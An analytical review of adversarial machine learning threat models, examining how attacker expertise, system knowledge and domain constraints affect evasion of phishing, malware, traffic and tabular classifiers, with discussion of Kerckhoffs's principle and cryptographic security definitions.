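Choi and colleagues then tried to infer attackers' goals and beliefs from simulated attacks on several kinds of model. They scored each inference from 0, meaning no improvement on the defender's starting assumption, to 1, meaning knowing the truth. For one set of nonlinear models with 12 inputs, the score for the attacker's goal was 1.00 after 100 attacks. The score for the attacker's beliefs about the model was only 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 after 1,000, and it stayed in that range after 5,000. With more evidence, a defender can tell a skilled attacker from a lucky one but may still not learn what the attacker knew.

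The defender may not need an accurate picture of the attacker. When Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker, they obtained roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement that came from knowing the real one. In a test on handwritten digits, the inferred beliefs described the attacker very poorly, with a score of 0.07 to 0.13, yet the defence achieved 95% to 97% of the possible benefit. The possible benefit was small, since full knowledge of the attacker raised the probability that the model gave to the correct digit by only 0.065.

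The method searches for an attacker whose best possible attack matches the one the defender saw. Someone who stumbled on a trick and stopped there did not choose it as the best attack based on any belief, so the method could attribute knowledge to a lucky guesser who never had it. It also has no term for domain expertise, because the beliefs it is meant to recover are about one particular model. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a defender could sort attackers into experts and novices from a log of their attacks.

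### Educated guesses in research

Some researchers now design attacks around guesses. Nassi and colleagues, whose work Apruzzese and colleagues describe, attacked the object detectors in autonomous cars. They guessed that developers tune these detectors to prioritize human silhouettes, since hitting a person is the worst mistake a car can make. If so, a flat image of a person might stop a car. They showed real cars such "phantom" figures, and the cars stopped.

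The guess was more about the developers' priorities than the model's parameters. It would be a natural guess for someone who knew about road safety but had never studied the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues say the whole ML system responded correctly, because it followed the policy its developers had chosen.

Zheng and colleagues attacked a real speech-recognition system that they knew nothing about and could not query. They reasoned that any such system has to turn natural speech into text, so adversarial audio might be more likely to work on an untested system if it shared the characteristics of natural spoken commands. This reasoning requires no facts about the target. Chen and colleagues had more information because they could estimate gradients for the systems they attacked. But they reported that existing gradient-based methods still could not be used directly against real speech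 recognition, and they too relied on knowledge of audio.

These researchers had good values for *p*<sub>1</sub>. A handful of published successes doesn't show how often such guesses are right, because researchers are more likely to publish a guess that worked than the ones that failed before it.

An attacker whose guess succeeds may also not learn why it worked. Pajola and colleagues found that certain changes to the characters in a text made Google Translate produce wrong translations. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot tell whether the preprocessing or the ML model was at fault. Without knowing that, the attacker may not know what to try next if Google fixes the problem.

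Sometimes the attacker has to guess the input as well. Nasr and colleagues studied an attacker who alters live network traffic to evade a detector. The alterations have to fit packets that haven't been sent yet, so the attacker must choose ones that will work for a range of possible traffic.

The most basic guess is whether the system has a particular component at all. Barradas and colleagues tested this with FlowLens, an ML system that identifies websites from network traffic. The researchers began with attackers who did not know that FlowLens existed, and who failed. They then gave the attackers more knowledge and capabilities. An attacker who only suspects that such a system is present falls between these cases. This attacker can prepare for it without confirmation, as the phishers who blurred their logos may have done, but the preparation is wasted if the suspicion is wrong.

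Apruzzese and colleagues welcome studies of attackers with little knowledge, but warn that it may be unrealistic for a very ignorant attacker to use an elaborate strategy if the same attacker could reach the goal more simply.

### Blind and informed guesses

None of these examples shows how much a better-informed guess helps, because none compares it with an uninformed guess under the same conditions. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of Android malware, comes closer to making that comparison. The detectors in the study classify each app by features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker can try to evade them by adding code from harmless apps to the malware until the harmless features outweigh the malicious ones.

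Two of the simulated attackers choose these pieces at random. The blind attacker draws from a bank of 33,280 pieces without knowing which features the detector uses. Many pieces have no effect on the detector or duplicate the effect of others, and the attacker may draw the same piece twice. The informed attacker knows the feature set and draws only pieces that add something new to the detector's input. For detectors with a fixed list of 10,000 features, this cuts the bank to 3,143 pieces. Both attackers see the detector's output after each addition and stop when it classifies the app as harmless or after 100 additions.

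Across the detectors that additions could fool at all, the blind attacker got an average of 62.3% of the detected malware through, and the informed attacker got 82.8% through. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the model, who picked the most effective piece each time, reached 96.4%. Knowing the features raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, or 60% of the difference between blind guessing and perfect knowledge. The gap between the blind and informed attackers may be slightly larger than these figures show, because only the informed attacker had to respect limits on how much an app can realistically change.

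The blind attacker's result is perhaps the more surprising, because it was slightly better than the 61.3% achieved by the paper's version of AdvDroidZero, a published attack that uses queries to guide its search. With 100 additions and a verdict after each, an attacker can often evade the detector without any theory of how it works. Additions also accumulate, unlike the tries in the simple model above, so a piece that fails to change the verdict may still bring the app closer to evasion.

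This compares attackers by their knowledge of the system, since the feature set is part of the detector, and not by their expertise in Android. An Android expert without inside information might guess that a detector looks at permissions and system functions, and so discard some of the useless pieces, but Herzog and colleagues did not test this.

The blind attacker isn't really a novice either. Earlier researchers had collected the code pieces and worked out how to transplant them into malware without breaking it, which takes considerable knowledge of Android. Both attackers benefit from this expertise when they use the bank of pieces, much as the user of a phishing kit benefits from its developer's skill. The simulation calculated the effect of each piece from stored data, so the attackers never had to build an app or repair one that crashed.

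Herzog and colleagues also tested detectors in which adding features to an app can never lower its malware score. No attacker evaded them, not even the one with perfect knowledge. In the simple model, this corresponds to a list on which every candidate is wrong, so neither a better order nor more tries can help.

This protection made the detectors worse at detecting malware when there was no attack. The best unprotected detector scored 48.1 on F1, a measure that combines how much malware a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct, while the best protected one scored 38.4. The guarantee also covers only additions, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features while keeping the malware working.

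## Why assume that the attacker is an expert, and in what?

Defenders usually can't tell how skilled an attacker is, so a threat model could either leave the skill level open or assume one. Apruzzese and colleagues assume an expert. Their one-paragraph reply to the reviewer omits several premises that its conclusion needs.

### The reply, step by step

Rearranged into steps, the reply goes like this:

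1. All the contestants had the same system knowledge, which was only that the detectors analysed web pages as HTML.
2. They clearly differed in domain knowledge.
3. Nobody can quantify that difference, and a contestant may have done well because of a lucky first guess.
4. For security purposes, a defender has to imagine an attacker who is an expert in the field.
5. An expert in the field does not necessarily have perfect knowledge of the target system.
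6. A threat model should therefore state what the attacker knows about the ML system, then assume expertise in every component the attacker is aware of.

The last step is advice on how to write a threat model. Apruzzese and colleagues don't claim that novices and experts are equally dangerous.

Most of the argument depends on step 4, but the reply gives no reason for it, and step 3 doesn't supply one. If nobody can measure expertise, testers can't grade attackers by it, but they could still assume an average attacker or say nothing about skill. We need further premises to conclude that they should assume an expert, and three that are common in security would be enough.

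One reason to assume an expert attacker is that the defender has no control over the attacker's expertise. A company can keep its training data on a private server and limit the number of queries, but it can't stop anyone from learning HTML.

Attackers can also hire or copy expertise they lack, as users of phishing kits do, but only up to a point. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter discussion from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks on malware detectors within a few hours of someone using them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the program that generates the malware. The program's author could do that, but someone who had only copied it might not be able to. Berlin was betting on his own company's product and gave no figures, but a copied technique plausibly goes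 out of date faster than the skill behind it.

The premise that matters most is that an expert can do whatever a novice can. Write *A*(*K*, *e*) for the set of attacks that someone with system knowledge *K* and expertise *e* can carry out, and *s*(*a*) for the probability that attack *a* succeeds. The defender's worst case is the best attack in the set:

*V*(*K*, *e*) = max *s*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*(*K*, *e*)

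If the expert's set contains everything in the novice's set, then

*V*(*K*, novice) ≤ *V*(*K*, expert)

A defence that holds against an expert's best attack holds at least as well against every novice. A tester who only wants to know whether the system is secure does not need to simulate novice attackers.

The inequality compares the best attacks available to each person, but an expert may not choose the best one. A tester who plays the expert has to try simple attacks as well as elaborate ones, because phishers' simple tricks, such as blurring a logo, are also available to an expert.

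### Why not assume perfect knowledge as well?

The same inequality holds for system knowledge. An attacker with the detector's code can do everything an attacker without it can, so *V*(*K*, *e*) ≤ *V*(perfect, *e*). If the inequality alone justified assuming an expert attacker, testers should assume perfect knowledge too, and there would be nothing left to specify in the threat model.

Apruzzese and colleagues reject that conclusion, so they need a reason to treat knowledge and expertise differently. The best one seems to be that defenders have more control over what attackers know about the system than over their expertise. A detector's owner can keep its parameters secret for a while and retrain it if they leak, but can't withdraw public knowledge of HTML. System knowledge is also easier to state precisely. A tester can write that the attacker knows the detector reads logos but not which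 logos it recognises, while "fairly good at HTML" is much harder to turn into a test.

The two assumptions also give the attacker very different amounts of help. A phisher with perfect knowledge of the detector can run a copy of it and check whether a page will pass before anyone else sees it, which makes the list of guesses in the earlier model unnecessary. An expert with no system knowledge still has to guess, but from a better list than a non-expert would have.

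### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The idea that a defender shouldn't count on an attacker's limitations is much older than machine learning. Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second, in the translation given by *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Security then has to come from the key, a small piece of information that the correspondents can replace. The army has to design the system as if the enemy already had a copy, but it doesn't have to publish it.

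In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon expressed the same assumption in five words: "the enemy knows the system".

Both men were writing about the enemy's knowledge of the system, but their reasoning extends naturally to skill, since an enemy can recruit a good codebreaker at least as easily as steal a cipher. Apruzzese and colleagues, however, apply this reasoning to skill and relax it for knowledge of the system, where Kerckhoffs applied it. They acknowledge that some researchers would say that defences against attackers with limited knowledge violate Kerckhoffs's principle, but they defend work on such defences.

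### How cryptography leaves out skill

Modern cryptography treats the attacker as an algorithm and limits only its resources, without assuming expertise. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) counts the algorithm's running time, the number of bits it reads and writes, and the number of queries it makes. The attacker's "advantage" measures how well it does, for example by its probability of forging a digital signature.

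A typical theorem has this form: if any algorithm can forge signatures within certain limits, another algorithm of similar speed can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. "Any algorithm" includes the programs that a beginner or the best cryptographer alive would write, and programs nobody has thought of. Skill affects which program a person writes, so a theorem about all programs doesn't need to mention skill.

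The expert assumption is much weaker. Someone testing a phishing detector can try a few dozen attacks, perhaps very good ones, but can't try them all. A few guarantees in ML security do hold regardless of the attacker's skill. Herzog and colleagues designed Android detectors in which adding features could never lower an app's malware score, so expertise would not help an attacker who could only add features. For most detectors, though, the evidence of security is that particular people tried to beat them and failed.

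### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

Even cryptography cannot always leave human knowledge out, and Rogaway's paper is about the exception. A hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a string of *n* bits, which software uses as the text's fingerprint. For this to be safe, nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two different texts with the same fingerprint. The obvious definition of an attacker's advantage is

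Adv(*C*) = Pr[*C* outputs *X* and *X*′ such that *X* ≠ *X*′ and *H*(*X*) = *H*(*X*′)]

and the obvious definition of security is that no fast algorithm *C* has a large advantage.

No hash function meets that definition. There are 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 1 strings of at most *n* bits and only 2<sup>*n*</sup> fingerprints, so at least two of those strings must share one. A program that simply prints those two strings is short, runs almost instantly, and has an advantage of 1. The program exists mathematically, but nobody knows which two strings to put in it. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that calling a hash function collision-resistant means that, as far as anyone can tell, "no human being knows the algorithm".

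Theorists usually avoid the problem by replacing the single function with a large family and drawing one member at random. The choice is public, but a short program can't contain a ready-made collision for every member. Rogaway finds this unnatural, because nobody claims to have drawn a real hash function such as SHA-1 at random. He keeps the single function and changes the form of the theorem. Since a collision-finding algorithm trivially exists, the theorem instead gives an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. So if nobody knows how to find a collision, nobody knows how to break the protocol.

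Rogaway doesn't require attackers to understand their own methods. In the stronger version of his approach, an attacker may rely on a sealed device, or on "having a brain in your head that does some task well". The second case could describe a phisher who knows from experience what works but couldn't write it down as an algorithm.

Like SHA-1, a phishing detector is a fixed function, so if it has any blind spot, there is a short, fast program that prints an evasive page. Such a program existed, in this sense, for all seven detectors on the first day of the 2021 contest, but the contestants still had to find out what it should print.

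Cryptographers can ignore an attacker's skill when a random choice or a hard mathematical problem protects the system against every algorithm. A fixed detector usually has neither, so its security depends on what people know and can discover. The expert assumption is therefore not simply cryptography's practice applied to ML, and researchers who make it have more need to say what the "expert" is supposed to know.

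### The rule applied to a phishing detector

Suppose a phishing detector has five components. A blocklist contains the addresses of known phishing pages. An HTML parser extracts forms and links from each new page. A logo recogniser compares the page's images with the logos of well-known companies. Text recognition reads the words in a screenshot of the page. Human analysts triage pages with uncertain scores. This design is loosely based on the commercial detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, with an HTML parser added.

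The table applies step 6 of the reply to three attackers. The first knows only that a web filter blocks listed pages, the second also knows about the logo recogniser, and the third knows about every component. "Aware" here means knowing that a component exists and roughly what it does.

| Aware of | Component | Knows | Is an expert in | Has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web filter only | Blocklist | Browsers refuse to open listed pages | Domain names and web hosting | What puts a page on the list, and how soon |
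| | HTML parser, logo recogniser, text recognition, human triage | Nothing | Nothing | Whether anything inspects the page |
| Web filter and logo recogniser | Blocklist | A recognised logo can put a page on the list | Domain names and web hosting | How soon this happens |
| | Logo recogniser | It looks for the logos of well-known companies | Image recognition and ways to fool it | Which logos it recognises, and how much distortion it tolerates |
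| | HTML parser, text recognition, human triage | Nothing | Nothing | Whether anything besides the logo matters |
| Everything | Blocklist | The other components and the analysts feed it | Domain names and web hosting | How soon a page appears on it |
| | HTML parser | It extracts forms and links | HTML and how browsers display it | Which forms and links look suspicious |
| | Logo recogniser | It looks for the logos of well-known companies | Image recognition and ways to fool it | Which logos it recognises, and how much distortion it tolerates |
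| | Text recognition | It reads words in a screenshot | Text recognition and ways to fool it | Which words raise the score |
| | Human triage | Analysts see the uncertain cases | How analysts judge a page | Which scores count as uncertain |

The attacker who knows only about the web filter would probably register many domains and move the page whenever one is blocked, with no reason to change the page itself. The attacker who also knows about the logo recogniser would alter the logo. If the logo includes the company's name, this may also stop the text recognition from reading the name, even though the attacker doesn't know that component exists. Apruzzese and colleagues found that phishers' image tricks typically targeted a name inside a logo, so such accidental success may be quite common.

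An attacker who knows about every component is still far from having perfect knowledge. Six of the 100 evasive pages that the researchers collected had neither a logo nor a company name, which leaves both recognisers with little to match. But a login page without any branding might look odd to an analyst and to the victims. How much branding to remove depends on the scores that trigger triage, which the attacker has to guess.

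One problem with the rule is that step 4 calls for an expert in the general field, while step 6 calls for an expert in the components the attacker is aware of. Apruzzese and colleagues treat these as the same, but they differ for the attacker in the example who knows only about the web filter. Step 4 makes this person an expert in phishing, and presumably in HTML, while step 6 makes them an expert only in web hosting.

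The other problem is that an expert in one component can infer that others exist. An expert in blocklists knows that something has to find the pages to list, and would expect automated detection. An expert in automated phishing detection would expect it to look at logos, because researchers have publicly described detectors that do. To apply the rule consistently, a tester would have to add whatever components the expert could infer to the attacker's knowledge, assume expertise in those too, and repeat until there was nothing new to add. For phishing, this would probably make the first attacker similar to the third. The attacker's inferences could be wrong, though, so the tester should mark these components as suspected rather than known.

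The result also depends on how complete the tester's list of components is, because an "attacker who is aware of everything" is aware only of what is on that list. The commercial detector uses the triaged pages to improve itself, so an attacker who knows this might try to get misleading examples into its training data, but the table has no row for training. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) lists every stage from planning to operation as a place to attack. The paper, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, recommends checking the reliability of the employees who label data and inspecting random samples of labels made automatically or by outsiders.

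### Does "aware of" let a defence depend on secrecy?

Step 6 gives attackers no expertise in a component they have never heard of. The owner of the phishing detector could therefore declare that attackers don't know about the text recognition, test the system against nominal experts who never try to fool that component, and report excellent results.

Another exchange with the reviewers deals with this danger, although it is not about expertise. A reviewer accepted that attacks with perfect knowledge are rare, and considered it reasonable for a defence to assume that attackers can only send queries. But the reviewer considered it unreasonable for a defence to work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing.

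Apruzzese and colleagues called the observation legitimate and agreed that, ideally, every proposed defence would work against attackers with perfect knowledge. But they were concerned that reviewers reject papers simply because the attacker knows less than that. They argued that a defence against an attack can be useful if the paper justifies the claim that the attack is likely in reality.

This is a fair point about which papers deserve publication, but testers still need a way to recognise the defences that worried the reviewer. They could describe the defence to the attackers and repeat the test with the same query access. Suppose the phishing detector blocks anyone who submits 50 similar pages. Attackers who learn of this limit can spread their queries over several accounts, but that takes effort and they still learn slowly, so the limit loses only some of its value. Suppose instead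 that the detector relies on a hidden check for one unusual HTML tag that a popular phishing kit always inserts. Once attackers hear about the check, they can delete the tag, and the defence loses nearly all of its value.

In the table, this test moves an attacker from "web filter only" to "everything" without giving them more queries. A large increase in their success rate would show that the defence depended on secrecy.

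The research contains few such comparisons. Only 24 of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed are mainly about defences, and most of those assume from the start that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite Song and Mittal, who studied attacks that reveal whether a person's data was in a model's training set. They found that the difference in accuracy between attackers with full knowledge and attackers with little was much smaller than earlier estimates. Where the difference is small, hiding the model achieves little. Hiding a component, such as a check, may achieve more, because an attacker who doesn't know that the check exists has no reason to build a substitute for it.

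### How expert is an expert?

Apruzzese and colleagues do not say how good their expert is. In the 2021 phishing contest, the Kaspersky team needed 320 queries for a perfect score, and CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000. Both groups would surely count as experts. A detector that cut people off after 1,000 queries would have stopped CUJO AI's testers but not the Kaspersky team, so whether it was "secure against an expert" would depend on who tested it.

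In practice, the attacker in an evaluation is about as expert as the researchers who carry it out. When their attack fails, the defence may be strong or the researchers may have missed something. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, recount how Athalye and colleagues re-examined defences against evasion. Most of the defences worked by hiding or distorting the model's gradients, which attackers use to choose how to change an input. Attackers who adapted to this could get round it with little effort. The original tests had overstated the defences' strength, and showing this took people who understood the weakness. This is probably the best evidence for assuming a highly expert attacker.

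One way to set the attacker's level of expertise is to follow Rogaway, who treats a hash function as secure as long as nobody knows a collision, so that its security depends on what people know at a given date. A threat model could likewise assume an attacker who knows every technique published for a component by the date of the test. This would give "expert" a definite meaning, because the tester could list the techniques and a reader could check the list. The list would omit techniques that criminals keep secret, so the result would still be too optimistic.

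Apruzzese and colleagues do allow threat models to record one other large difference between attackers, which is whether a state backs them. When asked about such attackers, they replied that a paper should say explicitly when it assumes an entire country is behind the attack and willing to invest heavily, but that this shouldn't be the default because even states have limited resources. But a state can use its resources to buy expertise, so it is odd for a threat model to record the budget and not the skill, unless the reason is that money is easier to measure.

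### Can one attacker be an expert in everything?

The attacker in the last five rows of the table is an expert in web hosting, HTML, image recognition, text recognition and the habits of security analysts. Few people are experts in all five. To get a spam post past all four layers of Facebook's defence, a person would similarly need to know about automation, fake accounts, normal user behaviour and image classifiers.

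"The attacker" in a threat model can be a team that combines these skills. Criminals can also divide the work without meeting, as the developer and the user of a phishing kit do. But having the right specialists does not guarantee success. Kaspersky's 2021 malware team combined data science with security expertise and came sixth.

Some combinations are also much less plausible than others. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a patient's file without raising an alarm, and who makes other requests as cover. The attack assumes that this person knows the detection model perfectly. When the attacker could see all of the hospital's access logs, the attack hid 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests. When the attacker could see only some of the logs,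 it hid 70% and 25%.

Even the partial view was generous to the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues set it at 30% of a week's log, about 24,700 requests, but they estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140. A doctor may well be an expert in how colleagues use patient records, but that expertise doesn't provide the other 24,000 or so requests or a copy of the model. Someone in the IT department might have both, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a person could bypass the detector altogether and wouldn't need the elaborate attack.

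The implausible part here is the attacker's knowledge of the system, not the assumption that the attacker is an expert. Stating that knowledge component by component, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, would have made the problem easier to see, because whoever wrote the threat model would have had to explain how a nurse came to know the model's parameters.

Eykholt and colleagues also think that strong assumptions about attackers have held back research on defences. Reviewers expect a new defence to be almost perfect against an "adaptive" attacker, who knows about the defence, can query the model freely and adjusts the attack in response. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software package for testing AI security, either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself. Yet published attacks send huge numbers of strange queries, which a defender could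 notice and block. Eykholt and colleagues complain that the convention of assuming an adaptive attacker prevents defenders from exploiting this weakness.

The component-by-component rule partly meets their complaint. A query monitor is a component, so the threat model should specify whether the attacker knows about it. An expert who does will try to make the queries look ordinary, and the tester can measure how much this slows the attack. The tester can then credit the defence for the delay, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

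An imperfect defence can still be useful against a strong attacker. Berghoff and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attackers might be able to get round any single AI-specific defence published by then. They recommended combining several measures at different levels, including ordinary IT security, rather than giving up on these defences. An attacker who is an expert in each component may still fail to beat all of them at once, and testing the components one at a time would not reveal this.

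### Attackers who don't know the system exists

The extreme case of limited awareness is an attacker who has never heard of the system. FlowLens, the traffic classifier mentioned earlier, runs inside switches, the devices that forward data through a network. It summarises the packet lengths and timing of each connection and uses ML to recognise particular kinds of traffic.

Apruzzese and colleagues praise the FlowLens study for including unaware attackers. They are not surprised that such weak attackers failed, but they argue that attacks that are easier to mount are more likely to occur, and that researchers should report unsuccessful attacks too. The result for unaware attackers is also needed to work out how much protection the owner would lose if attackers learned that the system exists.

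However, the failure of these attackers is less informative than it seems, because any reasonably accurate detector would pass this test. People who don't know about a detector do nothing to evade it, so FlowLens ran no separate attack for this case and cited its ordinary accuracy results instead.

Some of the traffic in the accuracy tests came from Facet and DeltaShaper, two tools that evade censorship by hiding data in Skype calls. Their developers were experts in disguising traffic, but they did not build the tools to beat FlowLens. In a compact configuration that stored 20 bytes per connection, FlowLens missed 7% of the Facet traffic and 13% of the DeltaShaper traffic. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate calls in the DeltaShaper test. Expertise in disguising traffic thus gave some protection against a detector the developers had not targeted. Step 6 would leave out this protection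 if it assigned no expertise to an unaware attacker.

The analysis changes considerably if the attacker knows that FlowLens exists, even if they know nothing about its models. Such an attacker could imitate the packet lengths of harmless traffic, transmit while a switch is reading out its measurements and resetting, or flood the switch with connections from random addresses to fill its memory. All three attacks require expertise in networks, and only the first has much to do with ML. The FlowLens paper suggests remedies, such as having several switches take turns so that at least one is always measuring. However, it discusses most of these attacks without testing them.

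An expert who learns that traffic passes through a switch with limited memory can think of several new attacks, while a novice who learns the same fact might not think of any. A result for attackers who don't know this fact is a poor basis for confidence, because the FlowLens paper and code are public and anyone can learn about the system in an afternoon.

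## What happens in experiments when domain knowledge is given or withheld?

Researchers can take away a simulated attacker's expertise and run the attack again, which nobody could do with the contestants in the phishing contest. The clearest experiments use tabular data, in which each input is a row of values, such as a loan application or a list of facts about a web page. In these experiments, domain knowledge mostly means knowing which rows could be real.

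### Records that cannot exist

Suppose a lender's model gives each application a risk score and rejects any score of 50 or more. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score depends only on how many accounts the applicant has open and how many they have ever had:

score = 50 − 3 × open + 2 × total

An attacker knows this formula and may change each number by up to three. The quickest way to lower the score is to raise the first number and reduce the second.

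| Record | Open | Total | Score | Decision | Could it be real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 6 | 10 | 52 | Reject | Yes |
| Attack that ignores what the numbers mean | 9 | 7 | 37 | Accept | No |
| Applicant opens three new accounts | 9 | 13 | 49 | Accept | Yes |

The second record fools the model, which computes a score for any two numbers, but nobody can have nine open accounts out of seven. A rule that every real input must satisfy is called a domain constraint. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give this very rule as an example:

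open_accounts ≤ total_accounts

Their attacks turn each constraint into a penalty, which is zero if a record satisfies the constraint and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For this rule, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so the impossible record has a penalty of 2. The attack then searches for a record that maximises the model's error minus the sum of the penalties.

Obeying the rule isn't always enough. A record with nine open accounts out of ten is possible and would score 43, but this applicant can't reach it by opening accounts, because each new account adds one to both the open count and the total. Opening one therefore lowers the score by only one point, while the ignorant attack was based on a gain of five points per step. Someone who knows how credit records work would see this immediately.

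Images hardly have this problem. Nearly any grid of pixel values is an image of something, even if it is only noise.

### Attacks on real objects

An attacker can avoid impossible records by changing the real object and letting the system extract the features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) sets out what a tester has to specify for such an attack: which transformations the attacker can apply, what the altered object must still do, how plausible it must look, and what preprocessing it must survive. The attacker may know exactly which features to change but not how to edit the object to change them. An edit may also have side effects. For example, code that adds a harmless feature to malware usually adds other features too.

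In this scheme, expertise affects which transformations an attacker can use. An experienced web developer knows many ways to rewrite a page without changing its appearance, while someone using a phishing kit has only those the kit provides. A tester could therefore distinguish the two attackers by their capabilities, without grading their expertise. Under the expert assumption, the tester would give both attackers the developer's longer list of transformations.

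Attacks on real objects take a lot of work to build and run. According to Simonetto and colleagues, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that attacks on features can substitute for them with much less work if they respect the constraints. The experiments below mostly attack features, so they test knowledge of the constraints rather than the ability to edit a page or a program.

### The same attack with and without the constraints

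Simonetto and colleagues treat domain knowledge as a separate dimension of the attacker, alongside access to the model and to the training data. They define five levels of access and split each by whether the attacker knows the constraints, which makes ten scenarios.

The researchers trained three types of neural network, RLN, TabTransformer and VIME, on each of three datasets. The first describes 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing, and has 14 constraints, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the full address. The second contains about 1.2 million loans from the company Lending Club and has 10 constraints, seven of them nonlinear. The third describes normal and botnet traffic on a university network and has 360 constraints.

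The main attack first tries two methods that follow the model's gradients. If these fail, it uses a genetic search, which creates many variants of a record, keeps the best and varies them again. The researchers measured robust accuracy, here the percentage of phishing addresses, bad loans or botnet records that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

The table compares two levels of access. In the first, the attacker has perfect knowledge of the model and its training data. In the second, the attacker has no access to either, and practises on a surrogate model trained on other data from the same source.

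| Dataset | Model | No attack | Perfect knowledge, with constraints | Perfect knowledge, without constraints | Surrogate, with constraints | Surrogate, without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | RLN | 68.1 | 0.1 | 54.2 | 23.1 | 68.0 |
| | TabTransformer | 70.6 | 13.5 | 67.1 | 20.0 | 69.1 |
| | VIME | 66.6 | 6.6 | 65.5 | 28.9 | 66.3 |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
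| | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| | VIME | 92.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Botnets | RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

On the loan data, the surrogate attack lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attacker didn't know the constraints, and Simonetto and colleagues describe the models as completely robust in this case. When the attacker knew the constraints, the same attack left accuracy between 20% and 29%. An attacker who knew everything about the model but not the constraints did much worse than one who knew the constraints but had never seen the model.

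The results reported by Simonetto and colleagues don't support their conclusion that "the attacker absolutely needs domain knowledge for successful attacks" on all three datasets. On the phishing data, an attacker who knew the model perfectly but not the constraints still reduced RLN's accuracy from 94.4% to 22.4%. Withholding the constraints never weakened an attack by much more than 10 points on that dataset, and the surrogate attack against VIME did slightly better without them. On the botnet data, surrogate attacks failed with or without the constraints, so we can't use them to judge the value of domain knowledge. Withholding the constraints had a large effect only against VIME, when the attacker had perfect knowledge of the model.

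The choice of attack explains part of the difference. Against RLN on the phishing data, the simpler gradient method left accuracy at 21.7% when the attacker knew the constraints and 90.4% when the attacker didn't. The genetic search left it at 23.6% and 24.3%, respectively. The search also tries to keep its changes small, which probably means they satisfy most of the phishing constraints even when the attacker doesn't know them. On the loan data, whose constraints are more complicated, the search was much less effective without that knowledge, leaving RLN's accuracy at 54.2% instead of 0.6%.

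The search that substituted for domain knowledge evaluated the model about 10,000 times for each record, far more than the phishing contest's winners needed for all ten pages.

Two details of the experiment affect how much we can conclude from these results. First, the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it produced a record that broke a constraint, even if the model misclassified that record. This makes sense if such a record can't exist or if the system would reject it. But if a lender never checks the figures applicants enter, an attacker without domain knowledge could do much better than the table suggests.

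It is also unclear exactly what the ignorant attacker lacks. Under the scenario definitions, anyone with the dataset knows each feature's type and permitted range, but the results section lists the ranges among the things the ignorant attacker doesn't know.

Domain knowledge mattered less against models that had undergone adversarial training, in which the developer adds evasive examples to the training data. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model, the adversarially trained RLN had a robust accuracy on the loans of 66.1% when the attacker knew the constraints and 69.0% when they did not. VIME was again an exception, with 14.7% when the attacker knew the constraints and 62.3% when they did not.

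The main text of the later version of the paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), no longer includes the ten scenarios or compares each attack with and without domain knowledge. The later version keeps the constraints and an improved form of the attack, and adds a dataset on intensive care patients and two more types of model. It makes a stronger case that the attack works, but the evidence on withholding domain knowledge comes from the 2023 version.

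### Learning the constraints from data

The attacker without domain knowledge in these experiments has thousands of genuine records but never looks for patterns in them. A more sensible attacker might notice that no applicant in the data has more open accounts than total accounts. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such patterns.

Their system uses a database technique to find rules about which combinations of values practically never occur. One rule might be that if all the links on a page are empty, none can lead to another site. The technique allows a few exceptions because real data contain errors, and the system keeps about 5,000 of the highest-ranked rules. It then attacks the model and repairs any record that breaks a rule, using a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

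Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the attacks without the rules to measure what the rules contributed. The attacker still knew the type and permitted values of each feature, and had perfect knowledge of the model. The table gives the percentage of attempts against a standard neural network that fooled it and satisfied the mined rules. The basic attack limits how far each feature can move, while the sparse attack is also designed to change as few features as possible.

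| Dataset | Basic attack, without rules | Basic attack, with rules | Sparse attack, without rules | Sparse attack, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 19.3 | 67.0 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| Bank marketing | 9.9 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 27.3 |
| Personal income | 16.3 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 32.4 |

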